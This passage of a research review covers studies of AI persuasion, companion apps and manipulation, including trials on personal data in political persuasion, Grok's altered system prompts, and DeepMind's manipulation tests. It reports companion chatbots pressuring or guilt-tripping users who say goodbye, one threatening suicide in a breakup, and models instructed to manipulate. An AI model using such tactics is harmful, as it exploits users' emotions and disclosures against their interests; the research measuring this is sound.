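On this evidence, a provider that wanted more disclosures would do better to keep people coming back and have its chatbot bring up emotional subjects and be moderately warm than to add a memory feature. Memory may still matter a great deal for what the provider can do with the disclosures afterwards, but neither trial has yet tested this. Kirk and colleagues had their chatbots try to change people's moral views and persuade them to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, but are reporting those results separately.

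The trials were also very short compared with real use. Someone who attended every session talked to the chatbot for at most about three and a half hours in the four-week trial and less than two hours in the five-day trial. Participants were paid to attend and talked about subjects the researchers had chosen. Most had not gone looking for a companion, and people who do may respond far more strongly than the average participant.

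People's opinions of a chatbot can also take weeks to settle. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had existing users of Replika and Character.AI talk to a plain chatbot once a week for a month. From the third week, their views of it moved closer to their views of their own companions. Only 84 of the 110 participants remained in the fourth week, so some of this change may be due to people who disliked the chatbot dropping out. But if the change is real, a study that stops after a few sessions may measure people's opinions before they have settled.

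Longer studies are feasible. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months, though its subject was loneliness. Study length matters particularly for memory because a chatbot accumulates more information about a user over time. A chatbot that can remember an argument with a sister after five days might, after five years, also remember the user's divorce, their diagnosis and everything they said about their boss. Switching to another chatbot would then mean explaining it all again.

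## Whether personal data makes political persuasion stronger

A provider that knows someone's fears and opinions could use them to choose arguments that suit that person. Researchers have mostly used political issues to test whether this works, because they can ask people for their opinions, have a chatbot argue with them and then ask again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test so far, with 76,977 adults in Britain.

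Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a few words. Most then talked to a model instructed to persuade them, for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, ranging from small ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. On average, a persuasive conversation moved people's attitudes by 9.4 percentage points compared with the control group.

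### Three ways of using personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues decided at random whether a model would have personal data to work with, and they tried three ways of using it:

1. **In the prompt.** The model received the participant's starting score and their written explanation of it.
2. **In training.** The team trained models on earlier persuasive conversations. About half of these came with the person's score and explanation, plus nine further details such as age, gender, education, party and trust in AI.
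3. **In choosing replies.** A second model, trained to predict which replies change people's minds, scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picked the best. For half of the participants, it also saw their personal details.

Together, the three methods added 0.43 percentage points (pp) to the effect of a conversation. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.22 to 0.64 pp. Personal data therefore helped, but no method added more than 1 pp in any experiment, and the elaborate methods did about as well as the simple one.

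Other changes to the models usually had larger effects:

| Change | Extra persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | +0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | +1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, freely downloadable models | +2.32 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
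| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |

The last three rows concern post-training, the training developers do after a model has learned from general text. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the team attributes the difference between them to OpenAI's post-training.

For commercial models, personal data compares better with other ways of increasing persuasion than the headline result suggests. Picking the best reply increased these models' persuasive effect by only 0.63 percentage points, and the larger models were not reliably more persuasive than the smaller ones. But instructing a model to use facts costs a provider almost nothing, and it increased persuasion about five times as much as personal data did.

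### Why facts mattered more

To find out what made some conversations more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o count the checkable factual claims in each one. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.30 percentage points. Using personal data increased persuasion by as much as between one and two additional claims would predict.

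The team assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could explain part of their persuasiveness. Still, most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion that the experiments produced.

A likely reason personal data adds little to political persuasion is that most people haven't heard most of the arguments about a given policy. A relevant new fact about hospital waiting times can sway both a young teacher and a retired plumber, and knowing which of them is reading helps only slightly in choosing the fact.

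Two techniques that depend on understanding the other person, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. In deep canvassing, the persuader starts by asking about someone's views and listening to them. Moral reframing ties an argument to the person's own values. These models had no earlier conversations with the people they were trying to persuade, so the results may not hold for companion apps, which might be well suited to both techniques.

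The emphasis on facts reduced accuracy. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. A Llama model was no more persuasive when told to make things up than when given the ordinary instruction to use facts.

### What the 81.2% figure compares

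People discussing personalised persuasion often cite a much larger number from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 900 people each debated an American political or social question for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4, arguing a randomly assigned side. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

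Debating GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view by 81.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an even chance means odds of 1. An 81.2% increase gives odds of 1.812, and to turn these back into a probability:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644, or about 64%

The increase in probability depends on the starting point. If the chance had been 10%, the same rise in odds would take it to about 17%. The result means that when a debate against GPT-4 and a debate against a human differed in persuasiveness, the GPT-4 debate was more persuasive about 64% of the time. It does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64% of its opponents. In a simpler analysis, the average difference was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

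The baseline for all of this is a human debater without personal data:

| Opponent | Change in odds | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Human without personal data | Baseline | 50% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | 55% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | 64% |

Only the last row differs significantly from the baseline. Its 81.2% increase combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the data. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the data, which is an increase of 48.7% (1.812 ÷ 1.219 is about 1.487).

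The original article reported that difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct p-value as 0.07, with a confidence interval for the difference from −2.9% to +127.6%. With 150 debates in each condition, the experiment was too small to show whether personal data helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

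Some later work still treats the 81.2% as the effect of personalisation. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) first describe the human baseline correctly. But when calculating their sample size, they call the figure an increase in the probability of persuasion "with personalization", which gets both the comparison and the unit wrong. Their experiment split 835 Americans into five groups, and texts that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. Every model in the study had personal data, so the study can't show how persuasive the models would have been without it.

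### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that each argued for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, people who talked to the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who talked to the one supporting Donald Trump. The differences in Canada and Poland were between 6 and 10 percentage points. Because these figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, the effect of either one alone was smaller.

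The findings on personalisation seem to conflict. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), Lin and colleagues first identified personalisation as the most effective strategy by analysing conversations afterwards. The chatbots in those conversations were already fitting their answers to people's stated political preferences. Such an analysis can mislead, because a chatbot has more chance to tailor its arguments to people who are open and engaged, and they may be easier to persuade anyway.

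The Polish experiment, with 2,118 people, was a better test because it assigned some of them to a chatbot that didn't personalise. Tailoring made no significant difference to how people said they would vote. Its estimated advantage was 1.8 pp for the chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski and −0.4 pp for the one supporting Karol Nawrocki, each plus or minus about 6 pp. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect several times as large as the 0.43 pp in the British study, so the two results are compatible.

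The one exception was that Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote after talking to a pro-Trzaskowski chatbot tailored to them, but not after talking to an untailored one. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such pattern, and if anything the opposite. The study made so many comparisons that the exception could easily be a fluke, although getting existing supporters to turn out may well be easier than converting opponents.

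In Poland too, the use of facts made a clearer difference than personalization. The chatbots supporting Trzaskowski and Nawrocki each shifted people's preference between the candidates by about 5 points out of 100 when allowed to argue normally. When the chatbots had to avoid facts and evidence, the shifts were 1.9 points for Trzaskowski and a statistically insignificant 0.4 for Nawrocki.

### Tailoring to jobs, hobbies and heartbeats

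Clumsy personalisation can make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues gave 407 people in Britain a fictional decision about a city's flood barriers, in which experts recommended setting aside money for risks. A chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same arguments for everyone, but for some people it said it would explain them "based on your background" and added analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. It was also warm towards some people, with praise and emojis.

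The plain, neutral chatbot reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either tailoring or warmth alone made the chatbot about 7 points less effective on a 100-point scale, but with both it did roughly as well as the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, since they added about 21 words and no information about the barriers. People may also have realised that the chatbot was trying to win them over.

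None of this detectably changed people's decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. But the city was made up, and participants had nothing to lose. A chatbot that announces a gardening analogy is also using personal data quite differently from one that quietly selects the argument most likely to worry a particular reader.

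Hidden adaptation looks more powerful in a very small experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Its 24 participants talked to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In some conversations, the model secretly received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before learning this, participants rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one.

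Their opinions also moved further. Across the whole study, people shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. The average extra shift was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, or about 9.5 points out of 100. That would be about twenty times the effect of personal data in the British study, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points.

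It isn't clear that the bodily signals made the adapting chatbot more persuasive. The ordinary chatbot lacked both the measurements and the instructions to adapt, so the instructions alone may have had an effect. The adapting chatbot also asked fewer questions (about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the ordinary one), and a chatbot that asserts more may be more convincing. A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heartbeat data.

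### Age and party are not confidences

In these experiments, the persuader typically knew only a few demographic facts, a stated attitude and perhaps a sentence or two explaining it. Someone who has used a companion app for a year may have told it why they stopped speaking to their father, what they are ashamed of and which arguments have changed their mind before. The experiments provide little evidence about whether knowing such things would make persuasion more effective.

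There is reason to expect that personal data might make political persuasion stronger. Many people don't think of themselves mainly in terms of their age or education, so arguments fitted to those traits may not feel relevant to them. Psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz have argued that personality and moral values would be better targets. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their failure to find an effect of demographic tailoring did not prove that personalisation can't work. They had described their findings as possibly a "lower bound" on what language models could do.

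Experiments with richer targeting have had mixed results so far. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people rated political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to give slightly more money to politicians who used them. But the study compared liberal messages with conservative ones, so a matched message only had to outperform one written for the reader's political opponents. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored messages with a generic one and found no clear advantage for tailoring.

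No published experiment seems to have tested whether a chatbot with a person's real, long chat history changes that person's political views more than a chatbot without it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues may come closest once its persuasion results are out, but its chat histories cover only four weeks of assigned conversations.

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten language models could persuade simulated people. For the debates, the simulated people's profiles were based on real Reddit users' activity and writing style. When the models could read these profiles, their persuasion scores rose by 18% on average, while inaccurate profiles brought little benefit. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions and also found that a model with an opinion had more influence when it knew the user's profile.

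In both cases, however, language models played the people. A model told to be a "results-oriented" person will probably respond well to an argument about results, because it is following its assigned profile. Real people are less consistent. Han and colleagues compared their simulated people with five human volunteers, and the persuasion scores in the paired conversations correlated at only about 0.45.

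### What one extra point means across a million users

The same average change in attitudes can have very different political consequences. Suppose a provider used personal data to persuade a million users, and this moved their average attitude by one extra point out of 100, more than twice the effect in the British study. Everyone might have moved by one point, for instance from 30 to 31, with nobody changing sides. Or 50,000 people might have moved by 20 points, from 40 to 60, while everyone else stayed where they were.

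As a rough estimate, if opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moved by the same amount, one extra point would move about 1% of users, or 10,000 people, across the midpoint. The measured effect of 0.43 points would move 4,300. Both figures assume that every user has a long political conversation with the chatbot. If only 5% did, the 4,300 would fall to about 215.

By the same method, the average persuasive conversation, with its effect of 9.4 points, would move about 94,000 of a million people across the midpoint of the scale. A provider trying to influence an election would therefore gain far more from getting users to talk about politics at all than from tailoring what it said to them.

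Not everyone who crossed the middle would change their vote. People choose a party for many reasons besides one policy, some don't vote, and other campaigns push them back. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Lin and colleagues measured something closer to votes, but they relied on what people said they would do. Their participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and it isn't clear how the effects would carry over to a real campaign.

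Small effects can still do harm, since a few thousand votes can decide a close election. But personal data has so far been shown to add just a fraction of a point, and a provider would take a large legal and commercial risk to gain it.

### Whether providers have steered political answers

Chatbots have pushed political messages that someone inserted on purpose. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about unrelated topics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic and violated xAI's policies. xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

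Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. This time xAI itself had changed the chatbot's instructions, telling it among other things not to worry about offending politically correct people. The company apologised and removed the instructions. It presumably hadn't wanted that outcome, but it had deliberately changed how Grok talked about politics. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek are a more lasting example, since they avoid subjects like the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeat the government's position on them.

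These cases show that a provider, or one person with the right access, can change the political answers of a widely used chatbot with a few lines of text. They don't involve personal data, since Grok's instructions were the same for everyone and nothing suggests that xAI targeted users based on what they had told the chatbot.

The influence operations that OpenAI has described in its public reports used ChatGPT mainly to write and translate posts, comments and articles. The operators were ordinary customers with no access to other people's conversations. There is no documented case of a political campaign or a government using private chatbot conversations to decide whom to target or what to tell them. Outsiders would have trouble detecting one, though, because only the provider can see both the stored conversations and the replies.

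Technically, a provider could easily combine the two. The system prompt and the user's memories already enter the same context window, so the provider could add one sentence telling the model to promote a candidate using whatever it knows about the user. European limits on political targeting might forbid this, but they wouldn't make it harder to do. People noticed Grok's behaviour within hours because the same strange answers appeared in public, under unrelated posts. If the slant varied by user and appeared only in private chats, users would have no one else's answers to compare with their own. Researchers could still look for it by giving test accounts different invented histories and asking the same political questions from each one.

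## Manipulative tactics in companion apps and in laboratory tests

A companion app's maker usually earns more when people stay longer, so it has a reason to make leaving harder. Many users announce that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three collections of chatbot conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". Such phrases appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of the other two collections. In very long conversations, the share could exceed 50%.

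### How six apps responded to a goodbye

The team then collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six popular apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the number was far larger than the team had expected. There were no manipulative replies on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, which is a company legally committed to a social purpose.

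| Tactic | Example | Share of the 374 manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
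| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

It isn't clear that anyone at these companies wanted the chatbots to talk like this. A company could have instructed or trained its model to be clingy, but the model could also have learned this from romantic fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and some users may want a possessive character who grabs them by the arm. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. Advertising doesn't explain the differences between apps, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts and Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps.

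Still, a company can read its chatbot's replies and change them. Flourish shows that a chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them into staying, although a single wellness assistant is not closely comparable to an app with many fictional characters.

### Why people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes. The software then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or a line based on one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these ways and rated, among other things, whether they would stop using such an app.

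| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting significantly longer than the neutral goodbye. The study's best-known figure, that engagement rose by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages after "one more thing", not to time. People stayed about six times as long, or an extra 82 seconds.

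Some of this engagement consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative farewell. In 75% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant, whose chatbot had said it feared being left alone again, reassured it by saying, "You have been more than enough." The participants had said goodbye because the software told them to, so they may have been easier to keep in the conversation than people with a real reason to leave.

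The team asked people how they felt when the reply arrived, then tested which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick complaint and left. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

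A follow-up with 1,160 people found the same pattern. Those told there was one more thing rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, versus about 51 after a neutral goodbye. Both groups rated their enjoyment at about 57. The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that people stayed, because the researchers randomly assigned the farewells but could not assign the feelings, which people rated only after the conversation ended.

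Whether "one more thing" is manipulative depends partly on what comes next. A friend who says it and then shares some news is giving a good reason to stay. In the experiment the line was scripted, so when people asked what the thing was, the model presumably had to make something up.

### What the tactics cost the company

The crudest tactics could drive customers away. People who read that the chatbot had tried to restrain the user or had begged them to stay were much more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. They were also more likely to think that the company deserved to be sued, though their average ratings on this question stayed below 40 out of 100.

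Fear of missing out kept people longest and did not detectably worsen any of these measures. In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. But those who read the exchange rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they apparently didn't mind enough to leave. Suspicion may still offer some protection. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reported that people who perceive an intention to manipulate them are less likely to stay out of curiosity.

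The readers were imagining an app they had never used, so their answers may not predict how many real customers would leave. If the answers are predictive, a company that tested different farewells and kept whichever produced the longest sessions would probably end up with the tactic least likely to drive users away. This could happen without anyone at the company deciding to manipulate people.

### Young adults who tried to leave

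Leaving an AI companion for good is harder than ending a chat. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Six of the relationships had ended.

One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support. She said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything." When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. A Kindroid user wanted to leave the app but kept returning because the animated companions seemed so lifelike.

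The most extreme case involved a character on Character.AI that insulted a young woman and told her what to wear. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man from a book the woman didn't know, so the model may just have been playing that role. She was frightened anyway, and said she was now scared to try another relationship with an AI.

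Another woman said that arguments with her companion cost her money. The chatbot would block her, and she would use up her free daily messages trying to win it back. The app then asked her to pay for more. This is the study's most direct link between an emotional tactic and a company's income, but it is one person's account, and it doesn't show that the company meant its chatbot to start arguments.

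Chen and Hiniker conclude that the companions are designed to hold on to their users. Their interviews and chat excerpts show what the chatbots did, but little about how the companies built them. The study also had few participants, all volunteers, and some had already posted about their relationships online, so it doesn't show how common such experiences are.

### Would the tactics work on a stranger?

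The farewell tactics did not depend on stored disclosures, so a provider could use them on someone it knew nothing about. In the study of six apps, the researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, and the chatbots turned clingy after four messages. In the experiments, everyone who received a given tactic saw the same line, whatever they had told Jessie. "One more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

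Guilt had no detectable role in the experiments, but participants had only fifteen minutes to build a relationship with the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen tactics based on guilt or obligation. Guilt might therefore work better on someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

In the interviews, the personal details that chatbots remembered mostly made people more attached. One woman felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small things she had mentioned long before. Another said she grew fonder of her Replika as it learned more about her, and she later hesitated to delete it. Such memories can make leaving harder even if the chatbot never mentions them when the user says goodbye. This effect is uncertain, though, because the memory feature in the four-week trial of relationship-seeking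 chatbots had little effect on attachment.

In one case, a chatbot came closer to using a disclosure against someone. A woman had told her Character.AI companion about her real boyfriend, and it acted jealous. When she visited him in another city, the companion sent her messages asking why she was with "a person and not me right now" and saying that it "could be better." Writing these messages required knowing about the boyfriend. But she disliked them and didn't say that they kept her on the app.

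A better test would repeat the farewell study with two sets of accounts, one new and one with months of made-up personal disclosures. If the older accounts received farewells that mentioned a disclosed fear of abandonment or recent bereavement, this would show that the chatbot was using personal disclosures to keep users from leaving. A further experiment with human participants would be needed to show that such farewells work better than stock lines.

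### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), tested whether a chatbot could change decisions that usually matter more than whether to stay in a chat for another minute. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

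Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments it was about an issue such as police use of facial recognition. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

- **Information cards.** People read short arguments that favoured one side, with no AI involved.
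- **Gemini with a hidden goal.** People talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to win them over to one side without lying or making things up.
- **Gemini told to manipulate.** The model had the same kind of goal, plus instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The table shows how many people switched to the side that Gemini or the cards favoured, among those who had started on the other side.

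| Subject | Information cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini was most effective in finance, where it also affected what people did with their money. About 60% of those who talked to it risked a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. In the policy experiments, Gemini persuaded more people to sign a petition but did not significantly increase donations. In health, it had no significant effect on what people did.

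The health result may have depended as much on the cards as on Gemini. The health cards were presented as reviews from focus groups and changed more minds than the cards on other subjects. People also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on medical topics may have made it follow its instructions more closely.

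Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants were more willing to act but less likely to strengthen the opinion they already held. A company that tested its model only on British and American users could therefore misjudge the risk elsewhere.

The experiments measured whether Gemini could move people towards an arbitrary goal, such as preferring one invented supplement over another. Nobody suffered real harm, and such a preference isn't a mistake. It is harder to test ethically whether Gemini could talk people into something clearly bad for them.

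### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Another language model searched Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an outside group. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But 49% of people changed sides in the first case and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

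The most likely explanation is that ordinary arguments caused most of the changes of opinion. Both versions of Gemini could give people reasons to change their minds, and facts were especially effective in the British experiments on political persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of opinion, whatever its cause, which is why they call the measure "persuasive efficacy".

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, so a simple count of cues mixes tactics that may persuade people with others that may backfire.

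Gemini may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that the tactics put people off. The researchers also did not correct the correlations for multiple tests, so some could be due to chance.

Errors in the count could hide a real relationship as well. The model that searched for cues was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% on a set of difficult ones. People also find manipulation hard to recognise. Experts and ordinary readers hardly agreed on a small sample of the difficult cases.

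The instruction to manipulate did make a difference in health, where 55% of people changed sides when Gemini had the instruction, compared with 41% when it had only the hidden goal. In finance, the instruction didn't significantly affect how many people changed sides, but it led more people to commit further to a fund they already preferred. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't known whether the cues produced these effects.

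*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models talk to GPT-4o, which played users with assigned personalities and weaknesses. Real people told Jessie that she was creepy, whereas these simulated users resisted less the more manipulative a model's replies were, with a correlation of −0.89. Emotional blackmail had one of the strongest links with giving in. But GPT-4o also scored the conversations, so it may have rated users as less resistant simply because the replies were more manipulative.

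### How AI laboratories treat the risk

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the manipulation level as covering models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm.

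Gemini 3 Pro did not reach this level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It was more effective than material without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier Gemini models. It also stayed below the alert threshold, which is meant to warn that a model may soon reach the critical level. The company says the manipulation level is exploratory and may change. A model can evidently stay below the alert threshold and still get most people who disagree with it to switch investments in an experiment.

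Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists the manipulation level in its latest version, 3.1, which the company published in April 2026, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework, which serves a similar purpose, had originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous AI. The company said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

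Later that year, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. Emotional reliance is closer to the problem with companion apps, because it concerns people who become attached to a chatbot at the expense of the rest of their lives. Both companies have also signed the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which names harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that signatories should assess. OpenAI is therefore still expected to assess manipulation, even though it removed the subject from its own framework.

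None of these thresholds fits clingy farewells well. DeepMind's level is about severe harm, and a companion that delays someone's bedtime by a minute doesn't cause severe harm, even if it does this to millions of people. The level also concerns misuse of a model, whereas the company running a companion app may itself benefit from the chatbot's manipulation.

The published evaluations also give the model little or no personal information to exploit. The DeepMind manipulation study doesn't describe giving Gemini any history of the participant, and it leaves highly personalised manipulation, companionship and romance to future research. King says the company is looking for an ethical way to test conversations about deeply held beliefs, where people might be easier to influence.

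Google DeepMind has tried the two halves of such a test separately. Its five-day trial of personalised advice gave a chatbot summaries of users' earlier conversations but didn't tell it to manipulate the users, while the manipulation study told Gemini to manipulate people but gave it no earlier conversations. A combined test would let a model look for weaknesses in what real people had confided to it. Researchers could limit the harm by asking for consent, using only mild disclosures and choosing a trivial goal, such as getting someone to pick one of two equally good pens.

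## Advertising based on chatbot conversations

A provider can make money from what people confide in its chatbot by using the conversations to choose which ads they see, even if the chatbot itself doesn't manipulate them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has chosen ads this way since December 2025, and OpenAI since February 2026. Their published rules differ most on how they treat emotional conversations.

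### Meta's rules

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to select the posts and ads they see on its apps. Someone who chats about hiking with Meta AI, the company's chatbot, might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. More than a billion people used Meta AI each month at the time.

Meta says it won't target ads using chats about religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, health, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. It introduces this list with "such as", so it may exclude other topics too, but it doesn't mention loneliness, grief or relationship trouble. The promise covers only ads, and the announcement doesn't rule out a chat about depression affecting which posts the user sees.

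Users can't opt out, as Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads*. They can adjust their ad preferences or avoid Meta AI. Even avoiding it may not be enough, because Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta AI about a user, according to Naidu's *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025).

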